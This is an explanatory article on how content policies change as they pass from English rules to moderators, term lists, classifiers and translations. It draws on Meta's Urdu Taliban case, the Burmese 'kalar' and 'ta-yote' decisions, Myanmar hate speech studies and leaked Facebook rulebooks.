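# What happens to content policies when they are translated for moderators and deployers

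## How a content policy reaches the people and models that apply it

A content policy is a written rule about what people may post on a platform or what an AI system may produce. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok publish such rules for their users, and companies that build AI models write similar ones for their models' answers. The companies mostly write these rules in English, but the moderators and programs that apply them deal with dozens of other languages, and most of the users who must follow them read something other than English. Several other documents, lists and sets of examples come between the English text and a decision about a post in Urdu or Amharic, and the meaning of the rule can change at each of them.

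Translation is only one possible cause when a company removes the wrong post. The rule may be vague in English too, the company may employ too few people who know the language, or a moderator may make a mistake. A removal in India in 2022 involved several of these problems.

### One rule, from its authors to a decision

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the post under its ban on "praise" of organisations it designates as dangerous, which included the Taliban. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the source of these details.

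Users see a content policy as the public rules a company publishes, which for Facebook are Meta's *Community Standards*. Each section opens with a "Policy Rationale" that sets out its aims, then lists what Meta forbids and what it allows only under conditions. In the section on dangerous organisations, Meta defined praise as speaking positively about a designated group, giving it a sense of achievement, arguing that its violence or crimes are justified, or siding with it ideologically. Users could still report on such groups, condemn them or discuss them neutrally, but they had to make their intent clear, or Meta would "default to removing content". The ban on praise and the allowance for reporting conflict whenever a newspaper reports something favourable about a designated group.

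Moderators, who decide whether a post breaks a policy, also work from internal guidance, which consists of longer and usually unpublished instructions, examples and definitions. Meta had two such documents for this rule, the Implementation Standards and the Known Questions. The Known Questions listed content that "seeks to make others think more positively about" a designated group as an example of praise. A moderator who knew the guidance well could have taken the school announcement for praise. The Oversight Board asked Meta to delete the example and to state in the Implementation Standards that news reporting may contain positive statements.

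A third layer consists of term lists, the words or phrases in one language or market that a company treats as signs of a violation. Meta's 2021 reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects Case About a Post Discussing the Situation in Myanmar*, explains that the company's policy staff and regional experts maintain lists of "context-specific terms and phrases". TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes text-detection models that also start from keyword lists. Many decisions about slurs depend on a single word, though the decision about the Hyderabad post did not.

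Companies also turn rules into training examples for classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled posts to pick out likely violations. A classifier can miss kinds of violations that the labelled posts don't cover. In April 2026, Meta agreed to audit the training data for its hateful conduct policy so that the data would include posts with emojis in all languages, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

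On January 20, a Facebook user clicked "report post" on the newspaper's post but didn't complete the report. The click triggered a classifier, which flagged the post as a possible violation and sent it to human review. An Urdu-speaking moderator removed it the same day, and Meta put strikes on the page and its administrator, who temporarily lost features such as live video. The administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking moderator upheld the removal. The post then entered a queue for probable mistakes, but nobody reviewed it there. The queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and Meta's software had given the post a low priority. Meta restored the post on February 25, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case.

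Meta could not explain why both moderators got it wrong, because it did not ask moderators to record their reasons. The broad definition of praise is the most likely explanation for the removal. The shortage of Urdu moderators helps explain why the mistake lasted five weeks.

Most removed posts receive fewer than two human reviews. YouTube removed 9,012,232 videos for breaking its guidelines in the last quarter of 2023, and automated systems were the first to flag 96.1% of them, according to YouTube's *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report*. Meta's *California Assembly Bill No. 587-22677 Terms of Service Report* (2023) lists about 682,000 US removals under the dangerous-organisations policies in one quarter, about 652,000 of them by automation. TikTok's automated systems check posts before they appear, remove clear violations and send doubtful posts to moderators. TikTok has also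 begun to use large language models for moderation, and Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

### Two kinds of translation

A policy is translated twice. People at the company first turn a principle, such as not helping terrorists win admirers, into English operating instructions that define praise, allow for news, and set a default for unclear cases. Someone then has to translate the instructions into another language. At Meta, the moderator often does this, because the company keeps its internal guidance in English and declined in 2021 to translate it. An Urdu-speaking moderator, for example, applies an English definition to an Urdu sentence without a written Urdu version of the definition.

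A fault in the operating instructions affects every language, including English, while a fault in translating them affects only the language of that translation. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a moderator reviewing English posts with the same guidance would have made the same mistake. For the Taliban post, the moderator plausibly would have. But the Oversight Board had also considered a number of complaints about errors under this policy, "particularly in languages other than English", so language cannot be ruled out as a contributing cause.

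Translating a rule can change its wording, its category boundary (the line between what it covers and what it doesn't) and its examples. The following cases are invented.

- **Wording.** A platform forbids "exposing" private individuals, meaning publishing their home addresses. The translator picks a verb that means undressing them, and users take a privacy rule for a rule about nudity.
- **Category boundary.** A platform forbids advertisements for alcohol. The translator uses the standard dictionary word, which people in that country apply only to spirits. Beer advertisements now fall outside the rule.
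- **Examples.** A rule against dangerous challenges mentions swallowing laundry capsules. Where people buy washing powder by the bag, the sentence is accurate and the boundary has not moved, but readers have lost their one clue to the kind of dare the authors had in mind.

The resulting mistakes are of two kinds. Over-enforcement means removing content the policy allows, as Meta did in Hyderabad. Under-enforcement means leaving up content the policy forbids, such as home addresses under the mistranslated privacy rule. The same mistranslation could also cause over-enforcement if a moderator used it to take down beach photographs.

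Global error figures do little to help find such mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a share of everything posted, not of everything removed, so it could still amount to hundreds of millions of mistakes. The figure also combines all languages. The Oversight Board had asked in an earlier case for error rates on praise and support of designated groups, broken down by region and language.

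Meta tracks under-enforcement by estimating prevalence, which is how common violating content is on its services. Its figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how reviewers label the samples. Because the estimate depends on these labels, it could hide a translation problem. If moderators in one language understand a category too narrowly, they will miss violations in their daily work, and reviewers with the same understanding will also miss them in the sample.

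### The counterparts in AI systems

AI developers have documents and tools that roughly match these layers. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a developer's AI models should behave. It resembles a platform's public rules, and developers turn such principles into training examples and instructions for grading a model's answers. A guardrail is a separate model or program that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs against a policy, much as a classifier checks posts.

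A deployer is an organisation that uses another organisation's model, such as a bank in Cairo that runs a customer-service chatbot on it. Social media platforms have no close equivalent. The bank may add its own rules in Arabic to a model whose developer wrote the specification in English. The chatbot then answers customers under two sets of rules in two languages, and usually no moderator with local knowledge reviews an answer before the customer sees it.

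### How many languages the public rules cover

Platforms often offer their menus and prompts in a language before they publish their rules in it. In early March 2019, Reuters found Facebook's Community Standards in 41 of the 111 languages it officially supported, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook's flood of languages leave it struggling to monitor content*. Facebook's moderators spoke about 50 languages at the time, and its automated tools for hate speech worked in about 30. A spokeswoman said Facebook chose languages case by case, considering whether a language had a "critical mass" of use, with no set number, and whether its speakers relied on Facebook as a main source of information. The rules ran to about 9,400 words and changed monthly, so each added language required continuing work.

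The number of translations then grew quickly. Meta (2022) added Hausa, Javanese, Kannada, Kinyarwanda, Malagasy, Malayalam and Nepali in the second quarter of 2022, bringing its total to 68. In January 2023 the media-support organisation Internews counted 76 languages for Facebook and 52 for YouTube in its review *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, which found serious faults in the translations for the four languages it examined.

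| Date | Platform | Languages with public rules | Languages the product supports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Facebook | 41 | 111 | Reuters, in The Express Tribune |
| September 2021 | Facebook | over 40 | not given | Meta |
| Mid-2022 | Facebook | 68 "translations" | not given | Meta |
| January 2023 | Facebook | 76 | 112 | Internews |
| January 2023 | YouTube | 52 | 71 | Internews |
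| April 2026 | TikTok | more than 40 | at least 8 more | TikTok |

The units differ slightly between rows. A "translation" can be a regional variant. For example, TikTok's list has separate entries for Spanish and Latin American Spanish.

The 2023 figures appear to be the latest full counts for Facebook and YouTube, although a California law should have produced newer ones. The provision, in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), requires social media companies to name the languages in which they offer product features but not terms of service. Meta listed no languages in its December 2023 response, stating only that it provides the "relevant terms and policies" in other languages if it offers products in them. That is hard to reconcile with the 36 supported languages for which Internews had found no Community Standards eleven months earlier. YouTube maintains that the law does not cover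 it and reports voluntarily, but it answered only for the languages that California's public health insurance programme uses.

TikTok gave the fullest answer in its filing of April 1, 2026, which lists 42 versions of its Community Guidelines, none in a language native to sub-Saharan Africa. TikTok offers some product features but no guidelines in eight more languages, including Filipino, Javanese and Albanian. It also reports moderating content in more than 70 languages, so by its own figures it enforces its rules in roughly thirty languages in which it does not publish them.

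### Which version counts

Meta treats the US English version of its Community Standards as authoritative. In the introduction, Meta says that this version is the most current and "should be used as the primary document". Facebook used nearly the same sentence in October 2021, with "master document" in place of "primary document". Meta therefore produces the other versions from the US English text, and a user who relies on a translation risks reading outdated rules.

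In December 2021, Meta changed the US English version of its rule on dangerous organisations from "we may remove content" to "we default to remove content" for posts with unclear intent. The Urdu and UK English versions still lacked the change when the Oversight Board ruled on the Taliban post in September 2022, according to the copy of the decision in CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law.

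Meta's target for such updates was six weeks. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* that it had translated most of the policy on time but had missed the Policy Rationale because staff kept the drafts of that section separately. It promised to merge the drafts and audit its translations every quarter. The outdated UK English text fits this account. The phrase "default to remove" needs no translation for British readers, so the failure was in publishing the update.

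The delay does not explain the removal in Hyderabad either. The moderators had their guidance in English, and the newspaper posted so soon after the change that even a prompt Urdu translation might not have been ready. A late translation instead hurts users, who could read in Urdu that Meta might remove an ambiguous post when the English text required moderators to remove it by default. Users would also struggle to prove the discrepancy later, at least in the four languages that Internews examined, because Facebook's archive of past policies in those languages held only English text.

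In August 2026, other parts of Meta's policy website were still missing translations. Notices in Vietnamese and Georgian said that Meta's list of Oversight Board recommendations was not available in those languages, and the text below them was in English. A Vietnamese or Georgian reader therefore needs English to find out which rules Meta has agreed to change, though the notices do not show that the Community Standards themselves are missing in either language. A similar notice in Indonesian appeared above Meta's reply on the Myanmar case, where the company explains why its moderators can work from guidance in English.

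## Myanmar and the Burmese words Facebook misjudged

Facebook had no Burmese version of its Community Standards in July 2014, when riots broke out in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. A false accusation that a Muslim teashop owner had raped a Buddhist employee spread from a blog to Facebook, and hundreds of people gathered around the shop. *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (McLaughlin, 2018) reports that two people, one Muslim and one Buddhist, died over the next few days and around 20 were injured. Over the following seven years, Facebook published a Burmese translation of the standards, removed posts for containing one common Burmese word, and lost an Oversight Board case about another.

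### The Burmese translation of 2014–2015

*The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, Rio's policy brief on Myanmar, reports that officials tried to reach Facebook during the riots, failed, and shut off access to the site. The government then invited the company to a public discussion in Yangon, where Facebook's director of policy for the Asia-Pacific region said it would speed up the translation of its user guidelines and code of conduct into Burmese. The translation appeared 14 months later, in September 2015. Facebook also worked with local partners on an illustrated Burmese edition, a spokeswoman said in *A War of Words Puts Facebook at the Center*, a 2017 New York Times article.

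The translation was useful because Facebook depended on its users to find bad posts, and people who can read the rules know better what to report. As late as the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found only 13% of the content it removed and relied on users to report the rest, according to company figures that Rio cites.

Reporting a post does little good if nobody at the company can read it. Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford University, visited Facebook's headquarters in November 2013 and March 2014 to warn about hate speech in Myanmar. Callan learned that one Burmese speaker, based in Dublin, was reviewing reported posts in the language, McLaughlin writes. Facebook would say only that its team had included Burmese speakers since 2013. The company went from two Burmese moderators to four in 2015, an election year, according to Reuters figures that Rio repeats. By November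 2018 it had 99 Myanmar-language experts, a spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar for its article *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*. The country then had about 18 million active social media users.

United Nations investigators four times reported a Facebook post that called for the murder of a human rights worker and included the line "Muslims are dogs and need to be shot". Each time, Facebook answered that the post did not break any specific Community Standard, according to the UN findings in The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018). Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the investigators had gone through a contact at the company. Months afterwards, they found at least 16 copies still online. A mistranslated rule probably doesn't explain the failure, since Facebook's hate speech rule covered such a post in any language.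 Either nobody with good Burmese looked at the post, or somebody did and misapplied a clear rule.

In 2018, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior military officials for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. A military campaign had driven more than 600,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. The Mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it said the response had improved in recent months. The Mission did not claim to know how far Facebook posts had caused violence, and it asked for an independent study. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

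Much of this hate speech was organised. Extremist Buddhist groups such as Ma Ba Tha (about which Facebook's guidance for moderators also contained an error) had dehumanised Muslims for years. The authorities condoned the groups' rhetoric and repeated its ideas in milder words. In September 2017 the army's commander-in-chief wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali population exploded" and that aliens had tried to seize land from local ethnic groups. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) later traced the military's part in the campaign through 43 Facebook pages, using posts from July to December 2017.

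A Burmese translation of Facebook's rules could not stop people who were spreading hate on purpose. A moderator in Dublin also could not have learned from it that "Bengali", the ordinary name of a neighbouring people, was used in Myanmar to deny that the Rohingya belonged there. Recognising that takes local knowledge, and Facebook had hired very few people who had it.

### The removal of "kalar" in May 2017

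In May 2017 dozens of people in Myanmar reported that Facebook had temporarily barred them after they posted the word "kalar". Burmese speakers use it for foreigners in general, and most often for people of Indian origin and their culture. Buddhist nationalists also use it as a slur against Muslims.

Facebook's policy took account of both uses. Allan (2017), one of the company's vice-presidents for public policy, explained in *Hard Questions* that Facebook would remove "kalar" when someone used it to attack a person or group, and would leave harmless uses alone. This distinction is sensible, but a term list by itself can hold only the word, not the condition that it be used as an attack. Facebook had made a simpler choice for "moskal" and "khokhol", which Ukrainians and Russians call each other, and had begun removing both words.

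A program that works from a term list searches each post for a fixed run of characters, in this case ကုလား ("kalar"). The Burmese words for chair, "kalar htaing", and split peas, "kalar pae", both begin with those characters. An English filter can avoid some false matches of this kind by requiring a space on each side of the banned word. This doesn't work in Burmese, because writers don't regularly put spaces between words, so the filter flags a post about furniture as hate speech.

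Users and reporters collected several harmless expressions that contain the same characters or sounds:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| kalar pae | split peas or chickpeas |
| kalar htaing | chair |
| kalar oat | camel |
| kalarkaar | curtain |
| kala-awe thee | a very hot kind of chilli |
| ku la | "cure?", from the verb *ku* and a question word |

A list of exceptions would handle the words for chair and camel. "Ku la" is harder because the characters belong to two unrelated words, and a program would have to work out the grammar of the sentence to detect that. Facebook removed one man's post in which he used the pun to ask friends where he could get his back pain cured. Exceptions also would not have helped people who wrote about the slur itself. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat posted to tell his friends that Facebook was deleting posts with the word "kalar", Facebook deleted his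 post and barred him from posting, liking and sharing for 24 hours.

Facebook did not describe its method. Allan admitted "trouble enforcing this policy correctly" and attributed it mainly to the difficulty of understanding context. The company did not answer AFP's questions for *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*. The pattern of removals strongly suggests string matching, and Rio describes the episode as keyword-based detection. But a moderator with poor Burmese and a list of slurs could have made some of the same mistakes, and Frontier Myanmar reports that Facebook lacked proficient Burmese reviewers at about that time.

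People in Myanmar soon began to test the filter for fun. One user wrote of wanting to sit on a chair, eat split pea curry and watch an Indian film, and added that this was a test of whether Facebook would remove the post. Facebook removed it, as well as another user's post asking whether doctors cure people. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* reproduces both. Protesters announced a Yangon event called "We own Kalar", and about 1,400 people had expressed interest by the afternoon of the day AFP reported it. The organisers complained that Facebook punished people for everyday words while fake accounts kept spreading abuse.

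Zin Win Htet, a Facebook user quoted by Global Voices, was glad to see Facebook delete nationalists' posts but thought the filter should also check the neighbouring words. Zin Win Htet spelled "kalar" with the symbols @# in the middle, presumably so that Facebook would not delete the comment. Anyone who wanted to use the word as an insult could have done the same, so the filter was likely to catch careless and innocent users more reliably than determined ones.

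The removals also damaged Facebook's relations with local technology groups, which had been reporting dangerous posts to the company for years. McLaughlin writes that Facebook did not consult or warn the groups about the new measure, and that angry users blamed them for it. Any of these groups could have told Facebook that the measure would also remove posts about chairs.

Meta has since described a much more careful procedure for slurs. Regional staff must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before adding it to a list, and they review the lists every year, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*. The accompanying guidance permits a word in its "alternative meaning", which would cover the chair, and in posts that discuss or condemn the slur. But when moderators lack context and see no permitted use, they "err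 towards considering the content violating". A similar default caused Facebook's next well-known mistake in Burmese.

### "Ta-yote", 2021

By 2021 Facebook had a team of Burmese-speaking moderators, but the company and outside translators still disagreed about what some posts meant. In January the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a post that Facebook had translated as claiming that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically". The Board's own translators translated the line as a remark about the "mindset" of male Muslims and did not consider the terms derogatory. A second Burmese case later that year raised harder questions about the rule itself.

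In April 2021, two months after a military coup, a Facebook user in Myanmar posted about ways to cut off the army's money and proposed giving tax revenue to a group of legislators who opposed the coup. In passing, the post attacked Chinese financial policy in Hong Kong, using the phrase "sout ta-yote". "Sout" is a profanity, which the user had shortened to a dollar sign, and "ta-yote" can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook translated the phrase as "fucking Chinese". About 500,000 people saw the post, some 6,000 shared it, and nobody reported it.

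Facebook found the post by accident. According to the Oversight Board's decision in case 2021-007-FB-UA, *Myanmar bot*, an automated process had picked a shared copy as a sample for training a classifier. A moderator labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it. A program then located the original, two more moderators judged that it broke the rules, and Facebook removed it the day after it was posted. The user appealed to Facebook, and a fourth moderator upheld the removal. All four moderators were on Facebook's Burmese review team. The user then appealed to the Board, asking for review by "someone who understands Myanmar Language".

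Facebook's rule banned profanity aimed at people because of a protected characteristic, such as national origin, but not attacks on countries. English speakers can usually make this distinction by choosing between "Chinese" and "China", but the Burmese word "ta-yote" covers both. Moderators therefore had to decide from the rest of the post whether the word meant the people or the country.

Because intent is hard to determine across millions of posts, Facebook had an internal rule that treated "fucking Chinese" as an attack on both the people and the state unless the user showed that they meant only the state. The public rules did not mention this default. A careful reader would have concluded that cursing a government was allowed, but would not have known that Facebook expected users to state the target explicitly.

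The Oversight Board asked two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, what the word meant in the post. Both said, without expressing doubt, that it referred to the state. The sentence was about financial policy, and the post used terms that the Myanmar government and the Chinese embassy commonly use for each other. The Board also considered the absence of user reports, which it acknowledged was weaker evidence. It ordered Facebook to restore the post.

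Facebook had grounds for caution. It pointed to reports of growing anti-Chinese feeling after the coup and to an alleged arson attack on a Chinese-financed garment factory in Yangon, in which several Chinese people were hurt, trapped or killed. The Board accepted that anti-Chinese hate speech was a serious concern, but said that removing harmless political criticism also carries high stakes in a country that has just had a coup.

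The four moderators may have disagreed with the Board's translators because they were answering a different question, not because they misread a sentence in their own language. The Board asked its translators what the writer meant, while the default required moderators to decide whether the writer had clearly ruled out the other meaning. A moderator could be fairly sure that the post was about the Chinese state and still remove it because it never used a word such as "government". The Board thought the context was clear enough even for the default, so in its view the moderators had also applied the default too strictly.

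Facebook's regional team knew about the double meaning and told the Board that people perceive "ta-yote" as an overlap between the country and its people. Under the default, Facebook treated this correct observation as a reason to remove the post.

The rule was faulty in English too. "The fucking Chinese tortured the people of Hong Kong" is also ambiguous, and a moderator following the default might well have removed it. But the rule did more harm in Burmese, because a Burmese speaker had to add an explanation that Facebook had never publicly asked for, while an English speaker could have written "fucking China" and stayed within the rules without thinking about it. The Board noted that the default could lead to disproportionate enforcement in languages where one word means both a country and its people.

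The mistake could also have spread through the classifier, since Facebook had used the removed post as a training example of hate speech. A classifier trained on enough such examples would treat Burmese-language criticism of China as an attack on Chinese people. The Board told Facebook to label the post as non-violating if it was still in the training data.

### The language of the moderators' guidance

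In its only formal recommendation, the Board asked Facebook to make its Implementation Standards, the detailed internal guidance, available in the language in which moderators review posts, starting where the risks to human rights are greatest. Facebook refused on September 10, 2021, saying that all its moderators are fluent in English and that a single set of guidelines, together with lists of local terms, keeps enforcement the same around the world.

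The Oversight Board repeated the request in a 2022 case about Arabic slurs, arguing that translated guidance would help moderators recognise when an exception applies. Meta refused again and gave fuller reasons. It said the guidance changes constantly, so translations could fall behind at irregular intervals and readers could not fully rely on them.

Meta's worry about delays is reasonable. In the Taliban case, its Urdu translation of one public rule was still out of date nine months after the English text changed, and internal guidance changes more often. If dozens of translations were out of date, two moderators could follow different rules on the same day without knowing it. A translator's mistake would also affect every decision in that language, while a moderator's misreading affects only that moderator's queue. It also isn't always obvious which language to translate into. The Board's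 Arabic recommendation exists in two wordings, one for translation into the dialects that moderators use and the other for translation into Modern Standard Arabic.

The argument about uniformity is weaker. When moderators translate the English rules in their heads, nobody can check the result, and two moderators may understand "direct attack" or "intent to insult" differently for years. A written translation would at least give colleagues and outside experts one reading they could object to. Meta already maintains lists of terms for individual markets and updates them as usage changes, so it accepts some risk of delay when it thinks local material is worth having.

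A moderator whose English is good enough to follow a meeting easily may still miss the difference between "refers to the state" and "refers solely to the state", which could have decided the "ta-yote" case. In its replies, Meta does not explain what level of English it requires or how it tests moderators' understanding of the guidance.

The Board's case for translation is also incomplete. All four moderators reached the result that Facebook's default favoured, which suggests that they understood the English guidance quite well. They would probably have removed the post even if Facebook had translated the default accurately into Burmese. Neither the Board's decision nor Meta's replies cite error rates for moderators working with translated guidance, so the benefit the Board expected is plausible but unproven.

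Translation might have helped earlier, while Facebook was writing the rule. Anyone translating "attacks on Chinese people are forbidden, attacks on China are allowed" into Burmese would immediately have had to deal with the ambiguity of "ta-yote". The translator could then have asked Facebook, which could have added a Burmese example, what moderators should do when a post's meaning was unclear. But Facebook would still have had to change the default. It would have been simpler to tell moderators to choose the more likely meaning in context, an instruction that works in English too. The Oversight Board also wanted Facebook to publish any internal guidance that changes how its public rules apply. That would have helped the user in this case more than a Burmese manual for moderators would.

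### Facebook moderation in Burmese in 2025 and 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would reduce its use of outside moderation companies over the next few years as more advanced AI systems took over some of their work. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), these systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. Adapting to regional usage would matter a great deal for "kalar" and "ta-yote". With the announcement, Meta published early test results on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but did not break them down by language.

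Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on Burmese. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group looked for hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok using keyword searches, the platforms' recommendations and tips from other organisations. It collected 612 posts, 232 of them on Facebook, and has so far analysed how Facebook handled those 232.

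The researchers included a post only if they judged that international human rights law would allow or require restricting it. They used the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework for assessing speech by its context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya, and a third targeted Muslims in general. Three quarters contained mockery or slurs, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat. Only 1% called for imminent violence, partly because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the study.

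The group watched the 232 posts for a month without doing anything. It then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those still online, and it appealed every rejection.

| Stage | Facebook's response | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 232 |
| After one month of observation | 132 posts gone | 100 |
| After reports on the remaining 100 | 3 accepted, 89 rejected, 8 unanswered | 97 |
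| After appeals against the 89 rejections | 15% accepted, 76% rejected, 9% unanswered | 84 |

In the end, 36% of all the posts stayed up. Of the 100 posts the group reported, 84 were still up after both the report and the appeal, which is the more relevant figure for someone who reports hate speech.

Facebook may not have removed all 132 posts that disappeared in the first month, because the people who posted them may have deleted some. The sample is also not representative of hate speech in Myanmar. The group judged posts by international law, not by Facebook's own rules. It argues that posts serious enough to meet its standard should generally break Facebook's rules too, which is likely for slurs against the Rohingya but less certain for other material. For example, one of the group's categories includes sweeping accusations against people of a "political identity", but Facebook's hate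 speech rule did not list political views as a protected characteristic when the Board quoted it in 2021. Some of the 89 rejections, out of 92 decisions, may therefore have been correct under Facebook's rules, but probably not all of them.

If Facebook relied mainly on term lists, it would probably catch slurs more often than accusations in ordinary words. The study found no such difference in the first month, when 59% of the posts in each category disappeared. By the end, 32% of the posts with slurs or mockery were still online, compared with 39% of those with collective accusations. Many posts belonged to both categories, so a difference this small means little.

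Meta also changed Facebook's global policy before the study began, announcing in January 2025 that it would make fewer mistaken removals and concentrate its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct then fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Human Rights Myanmar does not claim that this caused the results in Myanmar, and Meta publishes no figures for the country that could show whether it did. In its earlier *Meta/Facebook changes threaten Myanmar's digital space*, the group welcomed Meta's admission that it removed too much but warned that Myanmar could lose protection. The study measures only under-enforcement, so it can't show whether Facebook now makes fewer mistakes like the ones over "kalar" and "ta-yote".

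Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Accepted reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may close reports automatically at a deadline, but notes that batch processing or internal targets could also explain the times. Moderators' difficulty with Burmese, or with guidance in English, would not explain such uniform times. If the deadline explanation is right, nobody assessed most of the rejected reports, and translating the guidance would not have changed those outcomes.

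## Leaked rulebooks from Facebook and TikTok

The Oversight Board's decisions have exposed only a few sentences of Facebook's internal guidance, but journalists obtained much more. Between 2017 and 2020, several newspapers and websites published or described leaked rules from Facebook and from TikTok, which belongs to the Beijing company ByteDance.

Facebook wrote its guidance in English for moderators who dealt with dozens of other languages. ByteDance apparently drafted rules in Chinese, and TikTok's offices abroad received them in rough English. A good translator would have caught some of the mistakes in both sets of rules, but the more damaging faults were already in the originals.

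### Protected characteristics in Facebook's 2017 documents

In 2008 Facebook's rulebook was a single page. A former head of the content policy team told ProPublica that it listed things to remove, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". By 2013 the rules ran to 15,000 words. Moderators differ in what makes them uncomfortable, so a company that wants them all to make the same decisions has to define what they should remove.

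According to training documents that ProPublica obtained in 2017, Facebook told moderators to remove attacks on people based on a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or national origin. A group defined by two traits was protected only if both traits were on the list. One slide asked which of three groups the policy protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were both protected, while driving and childhood were not.

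Under this rule, Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because the adjective narrowed the target from a religious group to an unprotected subset. It removed a Boston poet's statement that all white people are racist. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that the system would protect "the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, answered that the policies had to apply to a global community and would not always lead to perfect outcomes. Their disagreement is about the rule's design and would be the same in any language.

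The rule for combining traits is easy to translate because it needs only a list and some logic. Facebook's rule on migrants is much harder to translate. After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, the company made migrants a "quasi-protected" group. Moderators removed calls for violence against them and dehumanising generalisations, but left up milder insults. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". Facebook explained that the ban on likening them to filth or disease applied "when the comparison is in the noun form".

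This category boundary follows English grammar. In Spanish, *son sucios* means "they are dirty", and adding one small word gives *son unos sucios*, roughly "they are dirty people". *Unos sucios* works as a noun but doesn't liken anybody to dirt, so a moderator who went by the grammar would remove a phrase that the rule wasn't meant to cover. An accurate Spanish translation of the slide would not be enough to prevent this. The translator would also have to know that Facebook was concerned about comparing people to things, and write a new Spanish example.

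### The New York Times documents of 2018

In December 2018 The New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's guidance that an employee had given to the paper. Facebook confirmed that the pages were authentic but described them as training material and said it had updated some of them (Common Dreams, 2018). The guidance consisted of PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets, and young lawyers and engineers at the company had written most of the additions, according to SiliconANGLE's (2018) summary of the Times's findings.

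Moderators had seconds to apply these rules and at times used Google Translate to understand a post, according to *Facebook moderators getting wrong interpretation of Indian law*, an agency report in NRI Pulse. A moderator who does this compares an English rule with an English translation that no longer shows any ambiguity in the original post. For example, Google Translate would have rendered the Burmese word "ta-yote" as either "China" or "Chinese" before the moderator saw the sentence, and that choice could have decided the case.

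Facebook (2018) replied the next day that its reviewers "aren't expected to rely on Google Translate". It said it hired them for their language expertise and cultural knowledge, trained them, and reviewed content in over 50 languages. The Times reported that moderators had to deal with more than 100. Facebook may well not have expected moderators to use a translation program, but it did not explain in the reply what they should do with a post in a language they did not cover.

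The company also denied that its rules were secret, saying it had published its internal enforcement guidelines earlier in 2018. That claim was too broad, since the default behind the "ta-yote" removal was still missing from the public rules in 2021.

The most serious error in the documents concerned Myanmar. The Times reported that a paperwork mistake had allowed Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group accused of fomenting genocide, to stay on Facebook for months. Facebook called the report incorrect, saying it had designated Ma Ba Tha a hate organisation in April 2018, six months before the Times first contacted it, and had immediately begun removing posts that praised or supported the group. But Facebook acknowledged that "one outdated training deck" had still been in circulation.

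A moderator who learned the rules from that deck would have left up posts supporting a banned group. Facebook's account and the Times's can both be largely true, because the company could have searched for such posts and removed them while some moderators followed old slides and approved others. Facebook did not say how many moderators had used the deck, or for how long.

This error happened because Facebook changed a decision without updating one of the documents that depended on it, not because of bad translation. Meta later made a similar mistake in the Taliban case, when it left its UK English rules out of date. Facebook's error gives some support to Meta's worry that translated guidance would fall behind.

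Another instruction in the leak required moderators to remove fundraising appeals for volcano victims in Indonesia because a co-sponsor was on Facebook's list of banned groups. Moderators who fully understood this instruction would have done more harm than those who misunderstood it.

### How an offence in Indian law lost its conditions

In one of the slides, Facebook told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law and that they should flag it for removal. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, told the Times that Indian law prohibits such posts only under certain conditions, such as when the author intends to inflame violence.

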